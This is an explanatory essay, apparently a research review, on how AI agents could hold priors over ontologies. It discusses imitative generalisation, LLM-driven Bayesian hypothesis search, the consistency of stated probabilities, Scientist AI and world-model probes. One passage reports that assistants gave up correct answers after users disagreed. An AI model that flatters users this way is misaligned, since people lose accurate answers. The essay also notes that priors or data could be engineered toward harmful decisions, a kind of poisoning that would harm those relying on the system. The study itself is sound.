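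### Imitative generalisation

Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version of the scheme with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. A network might learn that a husky is a picture with many white pixels in its lower half. This rule fits the labelled photographs as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf", but it fails on grass. The training has four steps:

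1. People judge how plausible various sets of written instructions are, and how well a label fits a photograph if the instructions are correct. Networks learn to imitate both judgements.
2. A search finds the instructions with the best total of log prior and log likelihood on the labelled photographs.
3. As the search moves to new instructions, people judge those too, and the networks train on the new judgements.
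4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to label the rest as they would.

If people consider the wolf-like description a thousand times as plausible as the one about white pixels, its prior probability is a thousand times higher. The labelled photographs favour neither description, so they leave that ratio unchanged. Few people could state such a number directly, so Barnes would have them compare two sets of instructions at a time. She also notes that if the instructions describe a distribution of beliefs instead of one hypothesis, and the search finds exactly the right distribution, the result is the same as a correct Bayesian update.

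A neural network may encode knowledge that is very hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photographs from written instructions alone. The instructions would have to explain how to find edges from individual pixel values and build up from there to ears and tails. She suggests giving the person a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But someone could label a snow detector as a husky detector without hurting performance on the training data. The scheme would then rely on people noticing that the detector ignores ears, tails and fur.

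Christiano came to share this doubt. He first imagined Z as a library too large for any person to read, with two models debating what it implied and quoting relevant passages to a human judge. In the comments, he expected Z would have to look much like the weights of a neural network, and wondered whether the scheme partly restated the original problem. Either version would also make Bensinger's vetting harder, since a person would be approving a prior over texts they had mostly not read.

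Kokotajlo raised another objection there. Suppose a network trains on 1,000 human answers, then answers 10,000 questions from the same pool, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering each question catastrophically. It has about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the scheme only guarantees good answers on average, but he thought it still helped, because without it the designers might not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

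Barnes describes imitative generalisation as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm, and neither she nor Christiano reports an experiment. Two systems from 2026 implement parts of the idea on small problems, using a language model for much of the work that Christiano assigned to people.

### Short descriptions paired with code

Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, wanted to model how people learn rules from a few examples. Each hypothesis h in their system has two parts, a description in English and a Python program that implements it. The description determines the prior and the program determines the likelihood. After examples e₁ to e_T,

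P(h | e₁, …, e_T) ∝ P(h) · P(e₁ | h) · … · P(e_T | h)

The language model GPT-4 writes both the sentence and the program, which avoids much of the difficulty of working out what the sentence predicts.

The system uses a form of sequential Monte Carlo. It keeps a small set of hypotheses, called particles. When a new example arrives, GPT-4 receives the examples so far and all the current hypotheses, and proposes revisions. The system weights each hypothesis by its prior and by how well its program fits the examples, then resamples the set, copying hypotheses with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

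The prior always favours short descriptions, but its formula varies between experiments. In one it is proportional to 1 divided by the description's length, in another to e^(−number of words), and in a third to 1 divided by the square of the number of words. Under these formulas, a five-word description is 2, 148 and 4 times as probable as a ten-word one, respectively. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did not need a single correct prior because they were trying to match human behaviour, but an agent's designer would have to choose one.

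The three formulas work as probabilities only among the few hypotheses GPT-4 has proposed, much as in the silent version of open-minded Bayesianism. They could not serve as a prior over all possible descriptions, because the number of possible strings of words grows with length much faster than any of the weights falls, so the weights would add up to infinity. Sentence length is also a poor guide to how complex a world is, as the witch example showed.

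The main test used 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, which Joshua Rule and colleagues had earlier given to human participants. A participant sees examples one at a time and predicts the output for each new list. Rule and colleagues had also built a learner that searches up to 500,000 programs in its own programming language for each new example. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that their system, with only five proposals, was far better than this learner at matching which rules people find easy or hard. On 70 of the 100 easier rules, their system also came closest to the human learning curve, which shows how accuracy changes from one example to the next.

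These figures measure how closely a system resembles people. A program that solved every task perfectly would do badly on this measure, so the comparison of five proposals with 500,000 doesn't show that the new system learns more rules. It does suggest that GPT-4 proposes the kinds of rules people think of. GPT-4's training therefore probably has more influence than the formula for the prior, since doubling a description's length only halves its weight, while a description GPT-4 never proposes gets no weight at all. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't learn anything the underlying model doesn't already understand.

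The order of the examples also matters. People who see the numbers 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order tend to settle on "numbers around 30". If 31 comes near the end instead, they tend to settle on "multiples of three" and ignore the exception. The system reproduces this effect. Exact Bayesian inference would not, because the product of the likelihoods doesn't depend on their order. But with a small set of particles, a hypothesis that fits the early examples badly may drop out, and it returns only if GPT-4 proposes it again. Reproducing the effect is a success for a model of human learning, but an agent that uses the method to choose between ontologies could reach different conclusions depending on which experiments it did first.

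In another experiment, the system is a shopping assistant that asks questions to find out which product a customer wants. It is hard to write a Python program that determines whether a shampoo fits an answer such as "something gentle", so a language model estimates the likelihood directly. A designer could likewise ask a model how well idealism fits each observation. The shopping assistant, however, already had a complete list of products, and customers know roughly what it means for a shampoo to be gentle.

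### How the prior drops out

Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, start from verbalized machine learning, in which the model that makes predictions is a text prompt. One language model follows the prompt to predict an answer, and another reads the mistakes and rewrites the prompt. In 15 runs on a simple straight-line problem, the mean squared error ranged from 1.08 to 48.30, so Zhang and colleagues keep ten prompts at once and treat them as samples from a posterior.

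Their prior is the probability that the language model writes a particular hypothesis in response to a neutral instruction such as "You are designed to do regression". They consider this probability intractable to calculate, so they only sample hypotheses from the model. Strictly, these samples do not come from a prior, because the model receives a batch of data before it writes its first hypotheses.

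One version of the system uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a posterior. At each step, the algorithm considers replacing the current hypothesis θ with a proposal θ′, and accepts with probability

α = min(1, [P(D | θ′) · P(θ′)] / [P(D | θ) · P(θ)] × q(θ | θ′) / q(θ′ | θ))

Here D is the data, and q(θ′ | θ) is the probability of proposing θ′ when the current hypothesis is θ. The ratio of priors makes the algorithm reluctant to move to an implausible hypothesis. The ratio of q's corrects for the proposer's habits, so that a hypothesis doesn't gain probability just because the proposer often suggests it. Zhang and colleagues can calculate neither ratio, so they leave both out:

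α = min(1, P(batch | θ′) / P(batch | θ))

In their classification tasks, a hypothesis gets a factor of 0.95 for each correct label and 0.05 for each wrong one, so the algorithm accepts a proposal with one more wrong label than the current hypothesis one time in 19. It always accepts a proposal that gets the same number right, however implausible the proposal is. Under the full rule, if such a proposal had a thousandth of the current hypothesis's prior and the q's were equal, the algorithm would accept it only one time in a thousand.

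The shorter rule would be correct if the language model drew every proposal afresh from the prior, without being given the current hypothesis or the data. Then q(θ′ | θ) would equal P(θ′), and the two missing ratios would cancel. The prior would still have its proper influence, through how often each hypothesis was proposed. But the model is given both the current hypothesis and its mistakes, so the ratios don't cancel. Zhang and colleagues accept that their samples come only approximately from the posterior, and they don't measure how close the approximation is.

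Their other version uses sequential Monte Carlo and has no acceptance rule. It weights each hypothesis by how well it predicts the 40 most recent examples, copies the better ones when a few hold most of the weight, and asks the language model to revise the resulting hypotheses. The prior doesn't appear in these weights either.

Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on sequences of four integers, labeled 1 if the sum is even and 0 otherwise. They used 100 examples for learning and 60 for testing, and repeated the experiment three times.

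| Method | Average accuracy on the digit-sum task |
|---|---|
| A single run of verbalized machine learning | 87.2% |
| An unweighted vote among five runs | 67.2% |
| The best of five runs, chosen by test results | 100% |
| Ten hypotheses with the acceptance rule | 90.6% |
| Ten hypotheses with likelihood weights | 100% |

In all three repetitions, at least one of the five independent runs found the correct rule, but wrong rules often outvoted it. Weighting by likelihood solves this, because a hypothesis that keeps predicting the labels correctly soon outweighs one that is right about half the time. The gap between 100% and 67.2% is therefore evidence for weighting by likelihood, and does not show whether the prior was good. The weighted system also took more than three times as long as the five runs combined.

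The figures for the acceptance rule are less stable. With ten hypotheses, this version averaged 90.6% in the main results, 97.2% in a test of the rule and 75.6% in a test of how many hypotheses to keep. Accepting every proposal gave 75.0%. Each experiment had three repetitions, so it is hard to say how much the rule contributes.

When the weighted system solved the task, its ten hypotheses were all versions of the same rule in slightly different words, and they agreed on every test example. A reader can vet them quickly. But the system treats each wording as a separate hypothesis, so an idea with many natural phrasings can take up more of the set than an equally good idea with only one. That would be a poor way to divide probability between ontologies, because rewording an ontology such as idealism doesn't make it more likely to be true.

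Both systems can search a large space of informal hypotheses with little help from their designers. In each, a language model determines which hypotheses the system considers. Piriyakulkij and colleagues base their prior on sentence length, while Zhang and colleagues do not know what prior their system uses.

### Asking for a number

Even if Zhang and colleagues could calculate how likely the language model was to write each hypothesis, that would not be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Stories that begin with a witch are common, and most true sentences about the ring world have never been written. The simplest alternative is to ask a model how probable a claim is and use its answer.

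Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether such answers are consistent with one another. Probabilities should satisfy

P(X) = sum of P(z) · P(X | z) over all possibilities z

The earlier calculation for idealism had this form, with z as a possible reading of the sentence. Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as a news source's past accuracy or an inspection log for a faulty machine. In the inspection log, z is the hidden fault. He asked each model for P(X), every P(z) and every P(X | z) in separate conversations. He then compared the model's direct answer for P(X) with the sum of P(z)P(X | z) calculated from its other answers.

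He measured the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. He also asked some of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". This let him separate gaps that change with the wording from those that don't.

| Model | Average gap | Variation between wordings | Persistent gap |
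|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The average gaps for the two most consistent models are less than two percentage points. The persistent figures are less certain, and only those for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku are clearly above zero. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's comes mostly from the wording. Averaging answers to several versions of a question would therefore reduce GLM's gap but leave most of Gemini's.

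Wording can matter a lot for improbable claims. A change of 0.64 in log-odds, the typical variation in Haiku's gaps, would raise a probability of 1% to almost 2%. All the models were nearly consistent when every number was given in the records. The gaps were largest for verbal descriptions of chains of claims, where Haiku's averaged 0.80. Informal ontologies are presumably more like these descriptions than like a table of fault rates.

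Potash also found that larger gaps were associated with larger errors in every model, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This could be useful for ontologies, where nobody knows the right answer and consistency is one of the few things a designer can check. But a model that gave idealism a probability of 50% under every reading would be perfectly consistent even if that probability was wrong.

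Potash's questions had exact answers that the models could infer from the records, so they tested reasoning from evidence more than prior opinions. He also chose questions whose main answers lay between 10% and 90%, and treated anything below 1% as 1%. Bensinger suggested that an agent could safely give the weirdest ontologies vanishingly small priors, but Potash's results don't show whether a language model can tell a claim that deserves a prior of one in a thousand from one that deserves one in a billion.

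### The prior in Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose to train a system for this kind of judgement. Their Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would explain the world and answer questions about it without having goals of its own. One part generates theories, stated in natural or formal language, that might explain the data, and another averages the theories' predictions to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the probability of an event from the probability of the words that describe it.

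*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses a prior over theories that is close to Solomonoff's, with the length of each theory measured in bits "in some chosen language". It leaves the choice of language as an important open question. A formal language would bring back the problem of choosing a reference machine, and English would make the prior depend on sentence length.

The choice of description language could affect safety. One reason to average over theories is to avoid relying on a single explanation. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and an action has a 90% chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. If their descriptions are equally long, the system puts the chance of harm at 45% and can refuse the action. If the chosen language makes the description of the theory that predicts harm 20 bits longer, the estimate falls below one in a million.

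The system can't list all theories, so the plan is to train neural networks to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would instead adapt an existing language model to generate explanations, so the first version would probably keep that model's tendencies.

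*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works with a vast set of natural-language statements, each either true or false. Its prior, P₀, assigns a probability to every combination of truth values. Conditioning P₀ on the data gives a posterior, which a network called the Predictor learns to approximate. The Predictor can answer directly or by averaging over possible explanations, and its training penalises the kind of inconsistency that Potash measured.

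In the training data, "Berkeley wrote that the world is made of ideas" counts as an observation, but "the world is made of ideas" does not. When somebody asserts a claim, the system has to consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for the assertion. Every ontology defended in the training data would therefore become a hypothesis, though repetition alone would not make it true. This is probably the most concrete version yet of the open-mindedness Kokotajlo asked for, but it covers only ontologies that somebody has already put into words or that the system itself proposes as explanations.

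It also raises Bensinger's question again about which statements are meaningful. A statement qualifies as a claim about the world only if it is definitely true or false. Bengio and colleagues would record "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" only as things that somebody said. Contested claims can be recorded the same way, so the system can learn from them without settling whether they have a truth value. But "the world is made of partless ideas" can get a probability only if somebody accepts it as a claim about the world, and the accuracy argument covers only claims with a definite truth value.

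Bengio and colleagues accept that a bad prior can make the posterior wrong, and that someone might engineer P₀ or the data so that the posterior leads to harmful decisions. In their safety argument, they measure danger by the posterior rather than by how the world is. If P₀ gives too little probability to an ontology in which some action is harmful, even a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly may understate the danger. More computing power would only bring an imperfect Predictor closer to the mistaken estimate.

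## Open-mindedness as a trained disposition

Bengio and colleagues would give their system an explicit prior, but most neural networks have none. Training adjusts the numbers in a network, called weights, until the network's outputs fit the data. None of these weights is the probability of an ontology, yet the network still tends towards some accounts of its data over others. If training could shape that tendency, it might instil the "general open-mindedness" Kokotajlo hoped for without anyone writing down a prior.

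### How a network comes to have a prior

Suppose two networks learn from a record of the ring world in which the brightness always moves to a neighbouring cell but never reaches cell eight. The record therefore doesn't show what happens after cell eight lights up. One network might predict cell seven or cell one, while the other, which fits the record equally well, might spread its prediction over all eight cells. These networks have different inductive biases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) connects inductive bias with the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely stated, the theorem is that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function could have generated the data. An algorithm can therefore do well only on some functions, those it tends to learn from limited data.

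A designer could measure this tendency by training the same kind of network many times from different random initial weights and counting how often each generalisation appears. The counts would play much the same role as posterior probabilities. If simple generalisations appear most often, the network has a simplicity bias. What counts as simple depends on the network's architecture and on how the designer encodes the data, much as program length depends on the reference machine. The designer usually has to find a network's biases by experiment, because counting the bits in a program can't measure them.

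Meta-learning gives designers more control, because they train one network on many tasks. Suppose a designer generates millions of short ring histories, 90% from Flashes and 10% from Particle, and trains a network to predict each next cell. Among the histories that begin with a move to a neighbour, about 31% come from Particle. In these histories, the next bright cell is each neighbour about 24% of the time and each other cell about 9% of the time. Training minimises the network's log loss, which is lowest on average when its probabilities match those frequencies. A fully trained network would therefore predict exactly as a Bayesian with priors of 0.9 and 0.1 would, even though it was never given those priors.

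In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the universal prior. They ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output. Since a program may run forever, they limited each program's length, running time and output length. They proved that as these limits rise, the predictions of a network that learns the data perfectly approach those of the universal prior. The proof assumes unlimited data, a network large enough to represent the result and a training method that finds it. They call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

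Most random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues obtained 137 times as many interesting programs by sampling from a different distribution. They proved that, under mild conditions, the new distribution still gives a universal prior, but for a different universal machine. Sampling differently to save computing time therefore also changes which ontologies count as simple.

In their experiments, larger networks generally predicted better. On sequences in which each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, the largest transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) matched the best possible predictor. Large transformers trained on random programs also transferred some of what they learned to other tasks. This is fairly close to the general disposition Kokotajlo described, since random programs can produce worlds that no designer has thought of.

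### What happens to improbable worlds

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* shows why a nearly perfect network may still fail in worlds that were rare in training. Let η be the number of bits by which the network's average total loss in training exceeds the ideal predictor's, and let w be the weight of a given world in the training mix. The ideal predictor's error bound still holds, but the network's total squared error in that world can be larger by an amount of order η/w.

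To see where η/w comes from, suppose a world begins with a history that has a one-in-a-million probability in training. A network could guess at random for the 10,000 steps after that history and predict perfectly everywhere else. Because the history is so rare, this would add at most 0.01 bits to the network's average training loss, even though all 10,000 predictions would be random guesses in the world that begins this way.

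The vanishingly small priors that Bensinger suggested would do little harm to an exact Bayesian, since a prior of one in a million on Particle delayed the right conclusion by only ten moves. In a trained network, the same prior may mean that training did little to make the network handle that world properly. Test scores might not reveal the problem, because the extra error, averaged over worlds in proportion to their weights, is only of order η.

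A designer can reduce the risk by making unusual worlds more common in training. Raising a world's share from one in a million to one in a thousand cuts the worst-case extra error by a factor of a thousand. The network then needs about ten fewer bits of evidence to favour that world, so its prior is no longer the one its designers think correct. This is probably worthwhile for a few strange worlds, but the shares of a very large number would add up, and the network would get less practice on ordinary ones.

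### Orbits without forces

A network that predicts well may not use the ontology that produced its data. Vafa and colleagues tested this by simulating ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and training a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

In Newtonian mechanics, the future of an orbit depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up its state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each using a different linear function of the state as the answer, and trained the network a little further on each. A network with a Newtonian inductive bias should give similar answers for orbits with similar states. This network often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

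They then trained the network to predict the force between planet and sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. An automatic search for the formula that best described the network's predictions found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses and did not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model given the true state as input.

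That comparison somewhat favours the other model, because a planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network may have been unable to infer the masses from positions alone. But a network that had learned everything except the masses should still have produced a force proportional to the inverse square of the distance, and none of the five formulas did.

Networks trained on the board game Othello showed a similar gap. The moves they ranked highest were legal about 90% of the time or more. Vafa and colleagues then trained them on new questions about the board and measured how consistently they gave the same answer for two records of play that lead to the same position. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer scored 0.70 after learning from 20 million games and 0.71 without that training. For Mamba, another architecture, learning from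 the games raised the score from 0.30 to 0.68. The networks tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, and telling such boards apart matters little for predicting the next move.

No observation can distinguish Particle from Dreamer, but Vafa and colleagues show that the ontology a network uses can still affect how it applies what it has learned to new tasks. Their probe requires someone to write down the correct state first, so it could not show that a network had discovered an ontology nobody else had considered. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa described the probe as a test bed for problems where people already know the true world model.

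*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) responds that the network lacked suitable inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close in space. *From Kepler to Newton* has the network predict coordinates as continuous numbers, which preserves the smoothness of space, and trains it to keep its predictions stable under noise. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates, but chose bins because they worked better. A designer who selects whatever predicts best may therefore make it harder for the network to find the right ontology.

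Vafa and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a network did recover Newton's law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into the architecture. This is close to the hard-coding that Kokotajlo objected to. Smoothness is a much weaker assumption, compatible with many kinds of physics, so it is a better model for a general readiness to find new ontologies. But it would not help in a world where conditions in one place were unrelated to conditions nearby.

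### Simple and general hypotheses

A new ontology is often attractive because one assumption replaces many. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested whether language models prefer such assumptions. They invented trees of concepts with names such as "wumpus", gave each concept members and properties, and hid some of the facts. The models then had to propose hypotheses to explain observations that depended on the hidden facts.

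Sun and Saparov illustrate their scoring with ordinary animals. The simplest explanation of their observations has three hypotheses, including "all rodents are mammals", each used three times. A clumsier answer includes separate hypotheses that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals, plus an unnecessary one about cats. Its five hypotheses are used ten times in total, or twice each on average. Dividing this average by the simplest explanation's average of three gives a quality of 0.67. An answer that fails to explain the observations scores zero.

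When a tree had one level and one hidden fact, every model explained the observations at least 80% of the time, usually with the simplest hypothesis. In trees with several hidden facts, accuracy for most models fell from above 80% to below 50% when Sun and Saparov added a second level. At four levels, every model still explained the observations at least 20% of the time but almost never found the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than an older model but showed the same gap between valid and simplest explanations. Training a small model on similar problems raised its rate of exact answers by 11% for one-level trees but only 1.5% for four-level trees.

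Models sometimes just repeated an observation as its own explanation, which is valid but explains nothing else, much as an agent might describe each flash in the ring without looking for a pattern. However, a poor score doesn't prove that a model lacks a preference for simplicity, since the model may have failed to find the simplest hypothesis. The test also counts any mention of an entity that isn't in the problem as an error, so it can't reward a model for inventing a new kind of thing, which an open-minded agent would sometimes have to do.

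Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared people with OpenAI's o1-mini on the number game, in which a player sees one to four numbers between 1 and 100 and judges which others belong to the same concept. Bazigaran and Sohn compared the answers for 255 sets of examples with those of a Bayesian model whose concepts included rules, such as "multiples of five", and intervals, such as "20 to 30". On a scale from 0 (identical answers) to 1, people differed from the Bayesian model by 0.36 on average and o1-mini by 0.56.

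People and o1-mini differed most after a single example. Shown only the number 15, people gave some weight to nearby numbers and other multiples of five, while o1-mini mostly accepted only 15. A version of the Bayesian model with no prior, which picks the concept with the highest likelihood, was the closest match to o1-mini (a difference of 0.42) and the worst match to people (0.66).

This version behaves so narrowly because the likelihood favours small concepts. If the examples are random members of a concept, "15 and nothing else" gives the number 15 a probability of 1, while "multiples of five" gives it only 1/20. A prior that favours the broader concept can offset this. People also seem to average over several concepts, since the model fitted them much worse, at 0.60, when it used only the most probable one. An agent open to several ontologies would also need to average over them, and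 keep considering accounts that fit less well while it has little evidence.

The number game provides little evidence about current models, because o1-mini dates from 2024. The model may also have interpreted the request for a direct yes or no more strictly than people did. But researchers can use the same method to look for a system's prior without asking for it, by giving the system very little evidence and seeing how far it generalises.

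### Training on uncertain answers

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) studies whether training can give a model probabilities that guide its actions. In each of the task's five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. It has to infer how much the user cares about departure time, duration, stops and price. Each preference takes one of five values, so there are at most 625 possible combinations.

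One copy of the language model Gemma 2 learned from the user's true choices, and another learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, including its mistakes. The copy that learned from the Bayesian agreed with it on 84% of new recommendations, and the other copy on 69%. The original model's agreement was near the one-third expected by chance. The two trained copies probably differed because a user's choice often depends on preferences that nobody could yet infer, while the Bayesian's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far. A model that imitates the Bayesian therefore gets practice in weighing that evidence.

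Agreement alone would not show that the model has beliefs about the user. Tsvilodub and colleagues could decode such beliefs from the middle layers of both trained copies, so they tested whether the beliefs affected the recommendations. They averaged the internal states from 500 cases in which the ideal Bayesian was especially confident of some preference, such as a dislike of high prices, and blended the average into the model's own state. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when, and only when, the new belief implied that it should. The copy trained on the Bayesian scored 0.77, while the copy trained on true choices scored 0.52, close to chance. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

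The copy trained on true choices therefore seems to have information about the user that it doesn't fully use. When Tsvilodub and colleagues calculated recommendations directly from its decoded beliefs, agreement with the ideal Bayesian rose from 69% to 78%. For the other copy, the same calculation added only two percentage points. Tsvilodub and colleagues still don't consider this other copy a fully Bayesian decision maker, because their changes to its beliefs had only a partial effect.

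Training can thus dispose a model to weigh hypotheses, at least when someone can calculate the right answers for it to imitate. In the ring, a designer could train a model on the predictions of a Bayesian who considers Flashes and Particle. The model would learn when to switch from one to the other, but it would not learn from those predictions to consider Lamp.

### Where the hypotheses come from

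Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that this limit applies to updating in general. Bayes' rule can't add to the claims an agent can express, or explain what any of them means. A learner could therefore update perfectly, and we might still be unable to explain how it acquired its ideas.

Wu's main example is causation. David Hume thought that after seeing many similar cases, such as one billiard ball setting another in motion, people feel their minds pass from the first event to the second. He thought the idea of a necessary connection comes from that feeling. If Hume was right, people don't get the idea by testing a hypothesis about necessary connections, since they would already need the idea to state the hypothesis.

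The strongest counterexample Wu considers is a learning model by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum. It starts with a meaningless symbol and learns laws that make the symbol stand for an intervention, an action that changes something from outside. Wu accepts that the model acquires a concept this way, but points out that its designers also supplied a logical language and ways of detecting events. Wu argues that updating alone is not enough, which does not rule out systems that combine updating with some other way of forming ideas.

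A neural network might be such a system. Training can create internal distinctions that nobody specified, and Wu notes that a network can predict like a Bayesian even if its weights weren't learned by Bayesian updating. So a network's open-mindedness may depend less on how it weighs hypotheses than on whether training made it form the right distinctions. The orbit experiments suggest that a network can predict accurately without forming them.

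Wu also raises a problem for models that learn only from text. They learn about the world from reports, and people don't report things in proportion to how often they occur. In one experiment Wu cites, text-only models' associations between objects and colours matched how often the pairs appeared in text more closely than they matched people's judgements of the objects' colours. A model's readiness to consider idealism could similarly reflect how much philosophers have written about it, which is weak evidence of whether it is true.

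### Discussing idealism and believing it

Developers can also describe in words how they want a model to treat open questions. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is a document of this general kind. Suppose a developer told a model to take every serious metaphysical view seriously. The model could comply by explaining idealism fairly, giving the best arguments on each side and not mocking idealists. These habits are useful, but they would not show what probability the model assigns to idealism, or whether it assigns one at all.

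Hume distinguished following a line of thought from believing its conclusion, and Wu applies the distinction to language models. A scientist can calculate with a theory she thinks false, and a model can report somebody else's confidence or reason within a story. Even when a system reports a correct probability, that doesn't show that the system uses it. Wu imagines two machines that must either repeat a bit or flip it, depending on a hidden switch. One example reveals the setting, and both machines then report it with certainty, but only one acts on it. The other always repeats the bit, so it is wrong whenever the switch is set to "flip".

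A model's answers also need to be stable. Wu cites experiments in which assistants gave up correct answers after a user disagreed or merely asked for reassurance. Changing an answer can be reasonable, because an objection may contain evidence. But if a model puts idealism at 5% in one conversation and 20% in another only because the second user sounded enthusiastic, neither number is much use as a prior.

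Wu also describes four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for attributing beliefs to a model. Its apparent beliefs should be accurate, consistent with one another, uniform across subjects, and used when the model acts. Nobody can check whether a model's beliefs about idealism are accurate. A designer could check whether they are consistent by asking the model in several wordings how probable each reading is, as Potash did with ordinary questions. It is harder to check whether the model uses these beliefs when it acts, because some versions of idealism make the same predictions as physics.

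If a model believes the probabilities it states, they would have to affect its other decisions. Suppose a charity asks a model how to divide its money between two research projects, one of which is worthless unless particles have experiences. If the model gives a 2% probability that they do when asked directly, its advice should reflect that probability, the cost of each project and the value of what each might achieve. If it recommends an equal split simply to be fair to both sides, its open-mindedness has changed how it speaks without giving it a probability that it acts on.

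Bayesian fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to act on such probabilities, but in the flight task an ideal Bayesian reasoner supplied the answers. The task also supplied the 500 cases that Tsvilodub and colleagues used to test whether the model's beliefs mattered. There is no agreed ideal reasoner for judging whether idealism is true. A developer could invent the probabilities and train a model to use them consistently, but the model's prior over ontologies would then be the developer's own.

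## Whether an agent's hypothesis space should be wide or narrow

A developer who chooses an agent's prior also chooses which ontologies to leave out. Kokotajlo wanted an agent to be able to consider any hypothesis that an intelligent person can. Bensinger expected that a safe agent might need a smaller hypothesis space than ours in some respects. The thread where they argued contains a good case for each side, and other writers have described further drawbacks of a wide space.

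### The zero-prior argument

The commenter glomerulus made the case for width, which has three steps:

1. An agent that gives a hypothesis a prior of zero can't come to believe it, whatever the agent observes.
2. An agent that gives a false hypothesis too high a prior will correct the mistake as evidence arrives.
3. A permanent mistake is worse than a temporary one, so designers should give every hypothesis some probability.

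In glomerulus's example, an AI that gathers information well could start with a prior of 0.99 on "the sky is orange" and still learn the truth almost at once. Suppose its camera is 100 times as likely to report blue if the sky is blue as if the sky is orange. The first report of blue lowers the odds on orange from 99 to 1 to about even. A second lowers the probability of orange to about 1%, and a third lowers it to about 0.01%.

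Including a false hypothesis also reduces predictive accuracy very little. If the ring agent moves 1% of its probability from its other hypotheses to Particle, the probability it assigns to any sequence is still at least 99% of what it was before, so its total log loss over an infinite future rises by at most 0.0145 bits. If Particle is true and the agent has left it out in favour of Flashes, its log loss grows by two extra bits at every tick after the first, forever. With 1% on Particle, the extra loss would be at most 6.6 bits in total. Even if a designer gave half of the probability to strange hypotheses that all proved false, the agent's total loss would rise by at most one bit.

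The first premise follows from Bayes' theorem, although an engineer can add a missing hypothesis later if the agent is still under somebody's control. The second premise is less secure because it depends on the agent getting evidence that bears on the hypothesis before doing anything important.

### Mistakes that evidence corrects too late or never

Particle and Dreamer predict the same observations, so no observation can correct a mistake in their relative priors. Suppose the ring's owner would gain 1 unit of value by switching it off, but if Dreamer is true, this would destroy a mind worth 10 units. The agent should advise against switching it off if Dreamer's probability is above 10%. If Dreamer deserves a prior of 0.3% and a designer gives it 30%, the agent will wrongly advise against switching the ring off, even after a year of observation.

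Another commenter, Shmi, asked how anyone could tell whether the simulation hypothesis was true, and what they would do differently if it were. Shmi thought that if people couldn't tell, or wouldn't do anything differently, they might as well give the hypothesis a probability of zero. In the ring, however, the owner has a reason to care whether Dreamer is true even though nobody can tell. Replying to Shmi, glomerulus agreed that a perfect simulation would contain no visible irregularities, but pointed out that an agent which saw something like magic should become more confident that it was in a simulation, or that someone was tricking it. An agent with a zero prior on simulations couldn't become more confident that it was in one.

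V_V pointed out that in some environments an agent may make a mistake it can't undo, such as dropping an anvil on its own head, before it learns to avoid it. According to V_V, the early papers on AIXI mention this problem but assume it away, and there may be no fully general solution. The agent needs either a prior suited to its particular environment or someone to supervise it.

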